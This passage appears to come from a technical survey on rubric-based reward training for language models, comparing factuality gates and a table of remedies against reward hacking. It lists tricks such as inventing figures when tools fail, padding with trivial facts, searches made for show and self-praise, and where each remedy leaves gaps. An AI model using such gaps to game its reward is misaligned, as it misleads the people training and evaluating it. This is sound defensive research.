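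A more tolerant gate preserves the training signal. If it allowed two bad figures out of 20, 68% of reports would pass at 90% accuracy, and all four reports would fail in only 1% of groups. But it would also pass the polished report with two invented figures. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, uses a softer factuality penalty whose strength depends on how well the answer does the task. If the penalty grows with the task score, weak early answers can improve before it takes full effect, but they can also contain invented claims with little penalty.

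A strict reward can work when the model is already capable. In *AdvancedIF*, the model scored 58.1 on the benchmark after training with a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, and 53.6 with a reward based on the share of criteria met. The benchmark counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, so the model's score of 51.4 before training means it could already do this for about half of the requests. This scoring also favours the strict reward, which uses the same rule.

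### The remedies compared

Several of these remedies can be combined, since they fail in different places. The table also includes those from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Trick it targets | Evidence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring rules with quoted evidence | Claims without a source | AgentScope's account, no comparison run | A judge has to read the tool log | Padding with trivial facts |
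| Cached tool results | Inventing figures when tools fail | AgentScope's account, no comparison run | Storage and engineering | Little practice with real failures |
| Penalty for too few tool calls | Writing without research | AgentScope's account, no comparison run | Almost none | Searches made for show |
| Asymmetric market reward | Made-up reasons for lucky trades | Training comparison with five seeds | A judge's check on each rollout | Lucky trades still pay |
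| Stronger judge | Undeserved credit | Paired training runs in two subjects | Up to 20 times the price of a cheap judge | Anything the rubric omits |
| Penalty for drift | Large changes in behaviour | Training comparisons | Less learning | Tricks close to the model's starting habits |
| ProRubric | Offsetting a key failure with easy points | Training comparisons in several subjects | Regrouping every rubric | Medical answers still worse than before training |
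| Coverage combined with a check on each sentence | Padding and false extra claims | Training comparison on medical questions | Judging every sentence | Depends on one model's verdicts |
| *Rubric Dropout* | Templates that satisfy fixed criteria | Comparisons at three model sizes, mostly single runs | Almost none | Quality still declines late in training |
| Evolving rubrics | Tricks that emerge during training | Benchmark comparison, and one small trial with a known trick | New criteria at every step | Tricks that every rollout shares |
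| Criteria against known tricks | Self-praise and unfinished answers | Sample answers | Two extra criteria per request | Tricks nobody has noticed |
| Criteria built from evidence | Vague or invented text that satisfies vague criteria | Benchmark scores, no test of cheating | Building and checking the evidence | False claims outside the criteria |
| Adaptive credit for abstaining | Guessing after a failed search | Training comparisons on short questions | Measuring success rates in advance | Giving up on hard questions |
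| Grounding and coverage added together | Unsupported claims and thin answers | Training comparisons with two small models | Judging every sentence | At least half of answers still contain an unsupported claim |
| Factuality gate | Offsetting invented data with polish | Calculation, plus one trial of an all-or-nothing reward | Little signal early in training | Undetected inventions, short safe reports |
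| Early-warning signals | None directly, but they show when to stop | Small sets of training runs | A few cents, or some extra model calls | False alarms, and faults the rubric omits |
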